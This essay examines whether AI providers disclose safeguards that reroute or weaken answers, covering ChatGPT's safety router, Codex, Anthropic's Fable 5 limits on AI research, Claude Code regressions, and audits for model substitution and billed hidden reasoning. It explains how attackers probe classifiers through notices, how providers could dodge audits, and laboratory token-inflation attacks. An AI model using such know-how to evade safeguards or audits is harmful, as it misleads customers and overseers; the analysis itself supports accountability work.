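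A service could meet that minimum by sending risky messages to a better model, whatever plan the user is on. ChatGPT once did this for free users, and doing it again for messages that show signs of psychosis could be cheap. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis* quotes an OpenAI estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier raised ten false alarms for every real case, and the better model cost ten times as much to run, the service would redirect 0.11% of messages and add about 1% to its computing bill.

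It is less clear whether this would help much today, because Luna and Sol score nearly the same on mental health. A stronger model would make more difference to questions about physical health, but redirecting every health question would be expensive, because more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Redirecting only those with signs of an emergency would cost less, but the classifier would have to recognise them, and it might miss the same cases that the weaker model misses.

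### Separating the plan, the model and the filter

None of these studies can separate the effects of the customer's plan, the model and the software around it. Shen and colleagues changed all three at once. Cantor and colleagues kept the named model the same, but the app differed from the API in its system prompt, filters and perhaps other ways that outsiders can't see.

Claude would suit a better test because its free and $20 plans both include the Sonnet model. Researchers could send the same messages to Sonnet on both plans, with the same effort setting and with memory and web search turned off. Any consistent difference would come from the plan. They could then compare Sonnet with Opus on the $20 plan to see the effect of the model.

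To find the effect of the system prompt, researchers could send the same messages to Sonnet through the API twice, once with no system prompt and once with the Claude app's system prompt, which Anthropic publishes. If the app still gave safer answers than the API with the same system prompt, filters or other hidden layers would be the likely cause. This comparison is harder for ChatGPT and Llama because OpenAI and Meta don't publish their apps' system prompts.

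Clinicians who don't know where each answer came from should rate both its potential for harm and its usefulness, since a blunt refusal can leave someone in a crisis without help. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 430 answers in each group, drawn from as many different messages as possible. Asking one question 100 times gives a reliable result for that question but little information about others, and Cantor's figures for the highest risk level are based on only six questions. Some of the messages should come at the end of long conversations, which Shen's study didn't test.

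Even this test would not separate the effects of individual filters, because only the provider can switch them off one at a time. Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies offer researchers a stable connection to the public version of each chatbot, so that they can test the product people use without automating a web browser. Researchers could also measure what each filter prevents and how many harmless questions it blocks if the provider let them turn it off separately.

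## Should customers be told when a safeguard changes an answer?

Customers can see when a service refuses a request. But when a safeguard instead passes the request to another model or weakens the answer, they may assume the result is the best the service can do. In three cases between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic introduced a safeguard of this kind without notifying every affected customer when it acted.

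### ChatGPT reroutes emotional conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) presented the change, along with new parental controls, as part of a 120-day plan. The blogger Reece (2025) welcomed the idea and regretted only that it hadn't come sooner.

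Users apparently noticed the switching before OpenAI said it had begun. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation, dates the discovery to 27 September, when technical data showed messages going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". In his statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), he explained that ChatGPT switched models temporarily, for individual messages, and would name the active model if asked.

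Users could find out about a switch only if they already suspected one. Someone talking to GPT-4o about a bereavement might have noticed only a change of tone. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying customers objected to the switching, that they couldn't turn it off, and that it wasn't very clear when it happened. The Decoder noted that the scope had also grown, from acute distress in the original announcement to sensitive and emotional topics in general in Turley's statement.

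Users who complained wanted to be told about the switch and to be able to refuse it. OpenAI could have labelled every rerouted answer and still declined to send a person in crisis back to GPT-4o. There was a good case for overriding the user's choice, because GPT-4o could be so flattering, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed to do it quietly. A notice might feel like a rebuff to someone in distress, but a label could name the model without mentioning the user's state of mind.

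According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve its safety routing system. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to the default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. When the default model handles distress well, ChatGPT has less need to switch models. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further work by OpenAI on risks that emerge gradually.

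### Codex sends suspected hacking to an older model

When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used cybersecurity classifiers to reroute high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* disclosed the rerouting, predicted that it would affect a very small portion of traffic, and warned that it might affect legitimate security work.

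Whether customers learned of a particular switch depended on the software they used. A test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a notice, and the API's logs recorded which model had answered. OpenAI promised notices in its other Codex programs within days. Until then, a programmer using those programs could select GPT-5.3-Codex and get work from GPT-5.2 without seeing a notice. This matters even if the work looks fine, because a security review that finds no flaws is less reassuring when it comes from the weaker model.

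Customers could report a mistake through a feedback command or regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity. OpenAI accepted that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check mostly individual requests instead of whole accounts.

OpenAI had already decided to tell customers about each switch but launched the safeguard before all the notices were ready, which is a smaller fault than deciding to hide the switches. By June, OpenAI had moved away from automatic switching for some newer models. With GPT-5.6, Codex showed customers a notice that a request needed further checks and let them choose whether to try a weaker model.

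### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

In its Fable 5 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (9 June 2026), Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers would pass requests to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request was passed on, and expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

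The announcement left out a fourth area. In section 1.5 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would also limit Fable's help with developing the most advanced ("frontier") language models. Its examples included building the systems that train such models and designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

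The card named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters and leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures are tiny across all customers but could be large for the few concerned. If the affected organisations send 0.1% of all traffic and account for nearly all the weakened requests:

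share of their requests affected = 0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

If they are heavy users who send 1% of all traffic, the share is 3%.

Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about helping other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and it wanted a technical barrier to using Claude to develop competing models. Its terms of service already prohibited this use, but some companies would ignore them.

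The backlash began within hours, and some of it came from people who usually sided with Anthropic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model to advance the frontier while holding others back. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he proposed that the company with the best model stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

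Anthropic backed down on 10 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement, which said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic would now let app users see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and would give API customers a reason for each refusal. It added the change to the front of its *System Card* (2026) the next day. The restriction itself remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic also defended it on national security grounds, saying that it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips. On 12 June, US export controls took Fable offline for unrelated reasons.

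### The arguments for and against hiding it

Anthropic defended the original design by arguing that a notice informs attackers as well as honest customers. Someone who sends enough requests can use the notices to work out what a classifier catches, so the company has to make the classifier broader and test it for longer. A hidden safeguard can target unwanted requests more narrowly. Anthropic said this had let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives. If so, most customers benefited, because they got the model sooner and fewer of them had harmless requests caught by mistake.

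There is some truth to this. Anthropic warned that the visible safeguard might cause more false positives, and complaints soon followed. It switched a commenter on the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* to Opus 4.8 while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. It also flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper from a reader of Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. These two anecdotes don't show how common such errors were. The first commenter added that Opus did high-quality work, so the error did little harm, and that they knew about the switch only because of the notice.

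The critics' most serious objection is that people build on the answers they receive. Suppose a researcher asks Fable to program two training methods, and the safeguard weakens its work on one of them. That method performs worse in the comparison, so the researcher abandons a good idea. A refusal would have delayed them by an afternoon, but the hidden change gives them a false result that they might publish.

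It is unclear how much worse the safeguard made the answers. Anthropic wrote only of limiting Fable's effectiveness and did not mention inserting errors. It reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by apparent distress in the model. It also reports that the version it launched produced no more apparent distress than the model without the safeguard, but this is little evidence of how good the answers were.

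Hidden weakening also casts doubt on answers that the safeguard didn't change. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes AI safety researchers who couldn't tell whether the safeguard covered their work and became very reluctant to use Fable. If 1.5% of requests concern machine learning, 50 requests come under suspicion for every one that Anthropic weakens. A visible classifier could make several times as many mistakes and still disrupt less work, because users it didn't flag would know that Fable had answered them.

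Customers also can't report a mistake they can't see. The provider loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier, and it could widen the safeguard without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's current practice supports the critics on this point. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company asks customers to report wrongly blocked requests because the reports help it narrow its safeguards.

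The remaining objection is that Anthropic has a commercial motive, since blocking work on rival models protects its business. Even the revised system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic's concern about safety may also be sincere, because a powerful model with poor safeguards is dangerous regardless of who profits from delaying it. But Anthropic may benefit from wrongly weakening a possible competitor's work, whereas wrongly blocking a biologist only annoys a customer. Customers therefore have more reason to want notice of these safeguards than of those for biology, although Anthropic originally gave them less.

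Interconnects asked why Anthropic hadn't used an ordinary visible classifier here as well. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic didn't also use them against cyberattacks, where the stakes seem higher. Anthropic's wish to launch quickly may explain the difference, but Lambert says a company shouldn't release a model until it can meet its safety targets.

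Lambert dislikes the restriction on AI research and wants Anthropic to exempt academics and non-profit researchers. He had expected some restriction eventually, but he says the silent manipulation reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open limit would have. Once the safeguard was visible, he could test Fable on his own work and see where it restricted him.

Independent testers need the same information. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but only 17.6% of those in which a safeguard had diverted work to Opus 4.8. The testers could calculate both figures because Anthropic's software recorded the switches in a separate log, though not in the answer itself. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable instead, the testers would have had only the combined score of 22.0%.

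### What customers see now

Anthropic's apps now notify customers when Claude has switched models and label each answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the customer switches back. Customers can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. The apps don't switch models for requests that try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar arrangements for Opus 5 and 5.5.

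The classifiers check everything Claude reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the customer didn't write can trigger them. A student might upload a long report and be switched to a weaker model because of one paragraph about a virus. The notice would show the switch, but the student might not know which page caused it.

Through the API, Anthropic blocks a flagged request and gives a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that some fallback answers carry no marker, for example when an earlier message has already moved the conversation to Opus. The usage data sent with each response records the switch reliably. Few customers of a tutoring app will see that data, so they learn about the switch only if the app's developer tells them. Anthropic could require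 developers to do so.

OpenAI's help page from June 2026 describes a different approach for some GPT-5.6 models. If a request needs an extra check, the customer sees a message about the delay. The answer continues if the check finds it safe, and otherwise the customer sees "This content can't be shown." Customers who don't want to wait can send the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable model, but OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling them. OpenAI also says that a notice doesn't by itself mean the customer has broken the rules.

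#### Checks on the whole account

Some checks depend on what the customer did earlier. If OpenAI's systems flag many of an account's requests as risky, the company may temporarily check every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. These checks have no fixed end date, and new risky activity can extend them. OpenAI planned to apply them across Codex and ChatGPT, so a security tester's work in Codex could slow down their unrelated questions in ChatGPT. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5, but its help page doesn't list them.

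Looking at the whole account can help catch attackers who divide harmful work into requests that each look innocent. But labelling individual answers doesn't tell customers that their account is under suspicion. Some of OpenAI's older messages told customers that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. The newer message says only that "this request" needs more checks, even when the account's history is the cause. A better notice would say that the checks apply to the account, name the general subject that caused them, and explain how they end.

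#### Reporting a mistake

Both companies invite feedback, but giving it doesn't amount to an appeal. OpenAI says that clicking the thumbs-down button doesn't immediately remove checks on an account. Customers whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. Anthropic has a feedback button and offers verified access for some professional work in cybersecurity and biology.

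Neither help page gives a deadline for a decision. That may be reasonable for a single blocked question, since reviewing every complaint by hand would be expensive, but it is less reasonable when a security firm loses its main tool for a week. Anthropic already publishes how many appeals against account bans it receives and upholds. It could do the same for blocked requests, which would give outsiders some idea of how often its classifiers are wrong.

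### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the answer began, according to Bricken and colleagues. Customers now pay for the tokens they sent if the block comes from the classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier model development, but not if it comes from another classifier, such as the one for cybersecurity. If a classifier interrupts an answer, customers pay for the input and the text they have already received. Any answer from the fallback model costs extra.

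Anthropic says it charges for refusals in three categories because free refusals help people who attack its safeguards. An attacker may need thousands of attempts, and charging for each one makes the attack more expensive. Anthropic says it chose the three categories in which its classifiers make the fewest false positives, so that it charges as few innocent customers as possible.

For a customer with a long document, a false positive can still be annoying. Take a biologist who sends 100,000 tokens of notes to Fable and wants a 2,000-token answer. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Interconnects put Opus at half that. If we ignore discounts and credits for cached text, the bills are:

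| What happens | Blocked request | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | None | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Classifier blocks Fable, Opus answers, refusal is free | $0.00 | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Classifier blocks Fable, Opus answers, refusal is billed | $1.00 | $0.55 | $1.55 |

Under the current rule, the biologist pays about 40% more than an answer from Fable would cost, for an answer from a weaker model. The extra charge would be only a cent or two for a short question, but it could add up to a noticeable sum for a company that processes thousands of long documents.

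The charge may also do little to stop the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts against an earlier set of classifiers. If each attempt used 2,000 tokens, all 198,000 would cost about $4,000 at Fable's launch price. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford it.

Anthropic could refund the charge when a reviewer agrees that the classifier was wrong. This would treat customers more fairly and keep most of the deterrent, because honest customers would have a reason to report mistakes and few attackers would want a person to examine their requests. Anthropic also currently earns a little money from some of its false positives, and refunds would remove that awkward incentive.

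### How much should a provider disclose?

A provider can tell customers that a safeguard exists, that it acted on a particular request, or exactly what triggers it. The three cases differ mainly in whether customers learned that a safeguard had acted:

| Case | Did the provider disclose that the safeguard existed? | Did customers learn when it acted? | Did they learn exactly what triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
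| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Yes, but the announcement described a narrower scope | Only if they asked | No |
| Codex, February 2026 | Yes | In some programs and in API logs | No |
| Fable 5's limit on AI development, at launch | In the system card, but not in the launch announcement | No | No, only examples |
| The same limit after the reversal | Yes | Yes, in Anthropic's apps and API | No, only examples |

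Anthropic's argument about attackers is a strong reason to keep exact triggers secret. It is also a weaker reason to avoid notices, because each one reveals a little about what the classifier flags. But Anthropic gives notices for cybersecurity and biology, where it worries about catastrophic misuse, even though this means accepting more false positives. If notices are tolerable there, it is hard to argue that limits on AI research need secrecy. The argument is not a reason to conceal that a safeguard exists, and Anthropic didn't use it that way.

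Wanting to launch quickly doesn't justify hiding a safeguard either. A company can launch with a crude but visible classifier and improve it later, as Anthropic did with biology. Customers lose more useful answers at first, but they can tell when this happens and use another model.

Customers need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer so they can protect their work. A general warning that some answers may be weaker is not enough, and it may lead people to distrust good answers. To contest a mistake, customers also need the broad category, such as biology, and a way to identify the request, but they don't need the exact rule. OpenAI could have given ChatGPT's users the same information without letting them turn off a protection meant for people in crisis.

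A researcher can learn from a notice that Fable has refused to help, but not whether Anthropic drew the boundary to prevent danger or to hold back rivals. To address the suspicion that it is using safety to protect its business, the company should describe the safeguard's scope prominently and let independent auditors examine the exact triggers in confidence. The auditors could then check whether the classifier blocks only the kind of work that the company says it blocks.

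A provider may sometimes need to keep an investigation secret. A bank doesn't have to warn a customer that it suspects them of fraud, and an AI company tracing a criminal network shouldn't have to either. But the bank can't secretly change the balance on the customer's statement while it investigates. Similarly, an AI company can monitor an account quietly, and refuse requests or close the account if necessary, without passing off weakened answers as its best work.

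However, software can notify customers only about distinct events, such as a block or a switch between models. If a developer trains a model to be less helpful on some subject, no such event occurs during the conversation. A strict rule on notices might therefore encourage companies to build more of their restrictions into the model. For those restrictions, customers would depend on the developer to disclose in the system card which abilities it had deliberately reduced, and by how much.

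## Can customers check which model they are being served?

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began to complain that it had got worse, although the menu still listed the same models. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the program seemed frozen. A message in the program explained the change. Users found the program less intelligent, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

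The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after a break of more than an hour, by deleting the model's old reasoning once when the user came back. Because of a bug, the software deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The bug also stopped the service from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes made some customers run through their allowances faster than usual. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.

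On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The model name in the menu stayed accurate throughout, because it refers to the model's parameters, and Anthropic had instead changed the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so a developer who used it to send the same task to Opus 4.6 at high effort would have got the same quality as before.

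Customers could hardly have worked this out themselves, because each change affected different people at different times. Anthropic itself took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. A loss of 3% is also very hard to detect from outside. If a programmer's success rate fell from 80% of tasks to 77%, they would need to run roughly 2,900 tasks before the change and 2,900 after it to have a good chance of noticing.

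### Four reasons a service can get worse

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting. It apparently did not announce the new line in the system prompt, since in its account it mentions telling users only about the effort setting. The deleted reasoning was a bug, which Anthropic could not have announced before finding it. None of the three was model substitution, because customers still got the model named in the menu.

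Customers see much the same thing in all four cases, but the remedies differ, and substitution is closer to fraud than the others. People who dislike an announced change need a way to switch back, which Claude Code had. An unannounced change calls for a notice. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who asked for one: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." A bug calls for a repair and perhaps compensation, and Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits.

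Users on Reddit complained that Claude Code passed parts of their work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Nobody has verified how often this happened. It is normal for a coding tool to delegate small jobs, but someone who chose Opus for its judgement may see little difference between delegation and model substitution, especially in an automated process where a mistake is discovered only several steps later.

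Customers with good records can at least show that something has changed. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 actions, and found that the tool had begun to edit code sooner and research it less. These changes were consistent with the causes Anthropic later gave. She could not have determined from her files which of the four explanations was right, and some commenters still suspect that Anthropic wanted to save computing and used speed as an excuse.

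A change in a model's behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean that it has lost ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, but neither could tell the difference. The result was therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, though the change could still break a program that relied on the old behaviour.

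### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Tests for substitution avoid this problem by checking whether the answers could have come from the named model, rather than whether they are good. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will answer the same question in different ways, and an auditor has to compare patterns over many answers.

The most direct method is to compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. An auditor might send ten prompts to each, repeating every prompt ten times. Software then measures how much the answers differ within each set and between the two sets. If the gap between the sets is unusually large, the models probably differ. To determine what is unusual, the software shuffles all the answers into two random groups, measures the gap again, and repeats this hundreds of times.

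One version of this test compares answers character by character, so trivial details can affect the result. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried it on a copy of the model Mistral 7B hosted by the company Hugging Face. The test flagged this copy in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one. After the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the copy in only 21% of trials.

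Their own method, the rank-based uniformity test, works like this:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary questions to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers to every question on a local copy of the model.
2. The local copy scores all the answers by how predictable it finds their words. A word that would have been its first choice counts as more predictable than one far down its list.
3. For each question, the auditor finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.
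4. If both are the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 questions, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the scale. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the service is probably running something else.

A dishonest provider can't easily recognise the audit and temporarily switch to the real model, because the questions are ordinary and the auditor asks each only once. In laboratory tests, the method was good at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It was moderately good at detecting models stored at 4-bit precision, a heavy form of quantization. For the milder 8-bit versions of two of the three models, neither this method nor the methods it was compared with did much better than chance.

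The auditor also needs a copy of the model, so nobody outside the companies can use this test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### How many questions an audit needs

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, an audit that needs only text from the suspect service and from one the auditor trusts. The auditor asks for something with no right answer, such as 16 random bits or a few random digits. Language models are bad at randomness, and each produces its own patterns. For example, at its lowest reasoning effort, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its "random" digit strings with 274.

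The auditor first collects strings generated by the genuine model and by cheaper models that a provider might use instead, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The auditor then sets a threshold beyond which strings count as "tells", meaning that the genuine model would rarely produce them. Before contacting the suspect service, the auditor also works out how many requests, or probes, to send.

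Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model for a share *e* of requests, and that *q* is the chance that an answer from the cheaper model is a tell. Each probe then has a chance of *e* × *q* of exposing the substitution. The chance that all *m* probes miss it is (1 − *e* × *q*)^*m*, which shrinks as *m* grows. To keep that chance below *d*, it is enough to send:

m = ln(1/d) ÷ (e × q)

In one experiment, a small model called Qwen3 0.6B ran at 4-bit precision in place of 16-bit, and 42% of its answers were tells. If a provider did this to 10% of requests and the auditor accepted a 5% chance of missing it:

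m = ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42) = 3.00 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 72 probes

It would take eight probes to catch a provider that substituted the model on every request, and over 700 to catch one that did so on 1% of requests.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the genuine model also produces a tell in 5% of its answers, an honest service will produce three or four in 72 answers and the dishonest one about six, a difference that chance could easily explain. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 5% as well, the auditor would need roughly 500 probes. Using only 72 works only if the auditor finds a threshold that the genuine model almost never crosses, and confirming this can take thousands of trusted answers.

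Even 500 probes are affordable, because each answer is only a few dozen characters long. A bigger weakness is that a provider could detect requests for 16 random bits, which few customers make, and answer them with the real model. The researchers disguised the probes as coin tosses, test assignments and lines in a device log, which got them past simple filters, but they accept that a provider able to recognise any request for randomness could still evade the audit.

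### What audits of live services found

Most success rates in this research come from substitutions that the researchers staged. IRIS, for instance, detected 85% of cases in which 30% of the answers came from another model. The researchers had mixed the answers themselves and excluded pairs of models that were too similar. Such results show which substitutions a test can detect, but they don't measure how often providers secretly make them.

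The most troubling evidence from live services concerns unofficial resellers, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 cheaply, or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. The researchers found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services. Eleven of the 24 offerings failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen questions with the known habits of many models. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

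When the researchers tried the fingerprint test on models whose identity they knew, honest services failed it 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a mistake. But a failure doesn't prove that the reseller was saving money. In two cases the answers resembled those of a larger OpenAI model than the one on sale, which would probably have cost the reseller more.

Passing the check did not guarantee quality either. All three resellers passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through each of them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers couldn't establish why. As with Claude Code, the right model may have been running with the wrong settings.

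Legitimate companies that host open-weight models also vary in what they serve. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, lets a customer choose the host. Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare hosts of the same model in pairs and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 cases. Some of the hosts openly advertised different precision, so this is not evidence of deception. But two hosts that advertised the same 8-bit precision for Mistral Nemo were perfectly distinguishable. In a smaller test, Zhu and colleagues detected a difference between the hosted Llama 3.2 3B and their own copy in 96% of trials at one host and 99% at another.

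*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one connection. The audit found that models had been substituted without notice and that bills were off by as much as 62.8%.

None of these substitution audits tested whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google replaces models within its own service. The study of shadow APIs used the developers' own APIs as its reference, and outsiders have no other reference for a model whose parameters are secret. They can save today's answers and compare them with next month's, but a difference would not show which of the four explanations is correct.

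### When an honest change looks like fraud

Another problem is that the tests compare the service being checked with one fixed version of the model, whereas providers of the most widely used services constantly adjust the settings around it.

In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding service in nine legitimate ways, for example with a different system prompt or with reasoning switched off. They applied six published tests, and each wrongly flagged the service as dishonest in at least one setting. With reasoning off, IRIS, the rank-based test and the comparison of answer sets each flagged it in every audit.

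In one set of experiments on open-weight models, false accusations of model substitution rose from 24% to 37% on average as the auditor went from one batch of tasks to four. The extra data made the auditor more certain of a real difference, but that difference was not caused by a change of model.

Tolerating larger differences does not solve the problem, because a legitimate change of settings can alter a model's behaviour more than a dishonest swap does. Some legitimate settings moved the coding tool further from its default behaviour than three altered versions of the model did, one of which was stored at 4-bit precision. A test lenient enough to accept all the legitimate settings detected none of the three altered versions.

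CertClaim instead asks the provider to list the settings it may use. The auditor tests the model in each one and accepts the provider's claim if at least one setting explains all the evidence together. With the same evidence, false accusations against the Qwen service fell from 69% to 1.4%. A dishonest provider could make its list very long, so customers would have to be able to refuse some entries.

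IRIS flagged a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort in 61% of audits, not far below the 78% for a switch to a completely different model. Its designers don't regard effort as a target for audits, because a provider paid by the token earns nothing extra by reducing it. That reason doesn't apply to flat-fee plans, where a cut in effort can matter to customers as much as a change of model. A useful audit would report changes in effort separately from changes of model.

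### Asking the provider to prove its work

A cooperative provider can offer better evidence of which model it is serving than the model's answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a small random sample of the provider's computations.

First, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, but it would no longer match if the provider changed them. While the model answers a request, the provider logs the numbers used to choose each word, which takes about a kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a code that would no longer match if the log were changed.

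The auditor sends requests like any other customer and asks for proof only after receiving an answer. The provider must then repeat the calculation at full precision in protected hardware and prove how far the logged numbers differ from the result. Small differences are normal because chips round slightly differently, but a cheaper model or lower precision produces many more large differences.

In tests on four open-weight models, the logging reduced the number of requests a server could handle by 0.3% to 1.0%. Proving one answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, so the auditor requests few proofs. A single check detected the substitution of a smaller model at least 42% of the time, but detected lower precision as little as 1.3% of the time.

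A low rate is enough if the auditor keeps checking. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check has a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest one, the formula from IRIS gives:

3.00 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 checks

For a service that answers billions of requests a day, this is a negligible number.

The system depends on the provider to publish the commitment, keep the logs and answer the auditor. It also proves only that the committed model ran, so someone would still have to confirm that this was the model described in the company's system card. All three changes to Claude Code might have passed the audit, because the right model was running each time.

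### Paying for reasoning that nobody else can count

Customers have even less evidence to check when they pay for reasoning they can't see. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons for providers to hide it: rivals could train their own models on it, attackers could use it to get around safeguards, and it might expose private information. Hiding it from rivals protects the company's business, but preventing attacks and privacy leaks can protect customers as well. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 showed customers only a summary, and OpenAI still billed them for the full reasoning.

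*Token Budgets* (2026) puts hidden reasoning at five to 50 times the length of the visible answer. At GPT-6 Sol's Enterprise rate of $10 per million output tokens, the reasoning behind a 500-token answer could cost from 2.5 to 25 cents. A customer billed 25 cents can't tell whether the question was hard, the model was inefficient or the provider made up the token count.

Researchers have proposed three ways to check the count:

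- With CoIn, the provider divides the reasoning into blocks and locks them in with a code like the one in IMMACULATE. An independent auditor then looks at a sample of blocks to see whether they make sense and relate to the answer.
- PALACE estimates from the question and answer how much reasoning the model probably needed, and flags bills that are far from the estimate.
- A statistical audit looks at whether the reported counts are plausible over many requests. It is for cases where customers can see the text but, as with the word "Damascus" earlier, can't be sure how the model split it into tokens.

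Hoque and colleagues tested all three and found that a dishonest provider could evade each of them. Against CoIn, it could charge about $1,569, undetected, for reasoning that should have cost $100. Even when all the reasoning was visible, it could overstate the count by half without being caught. These were laboratory attacks, and they don't show that any company overcharges in this way.

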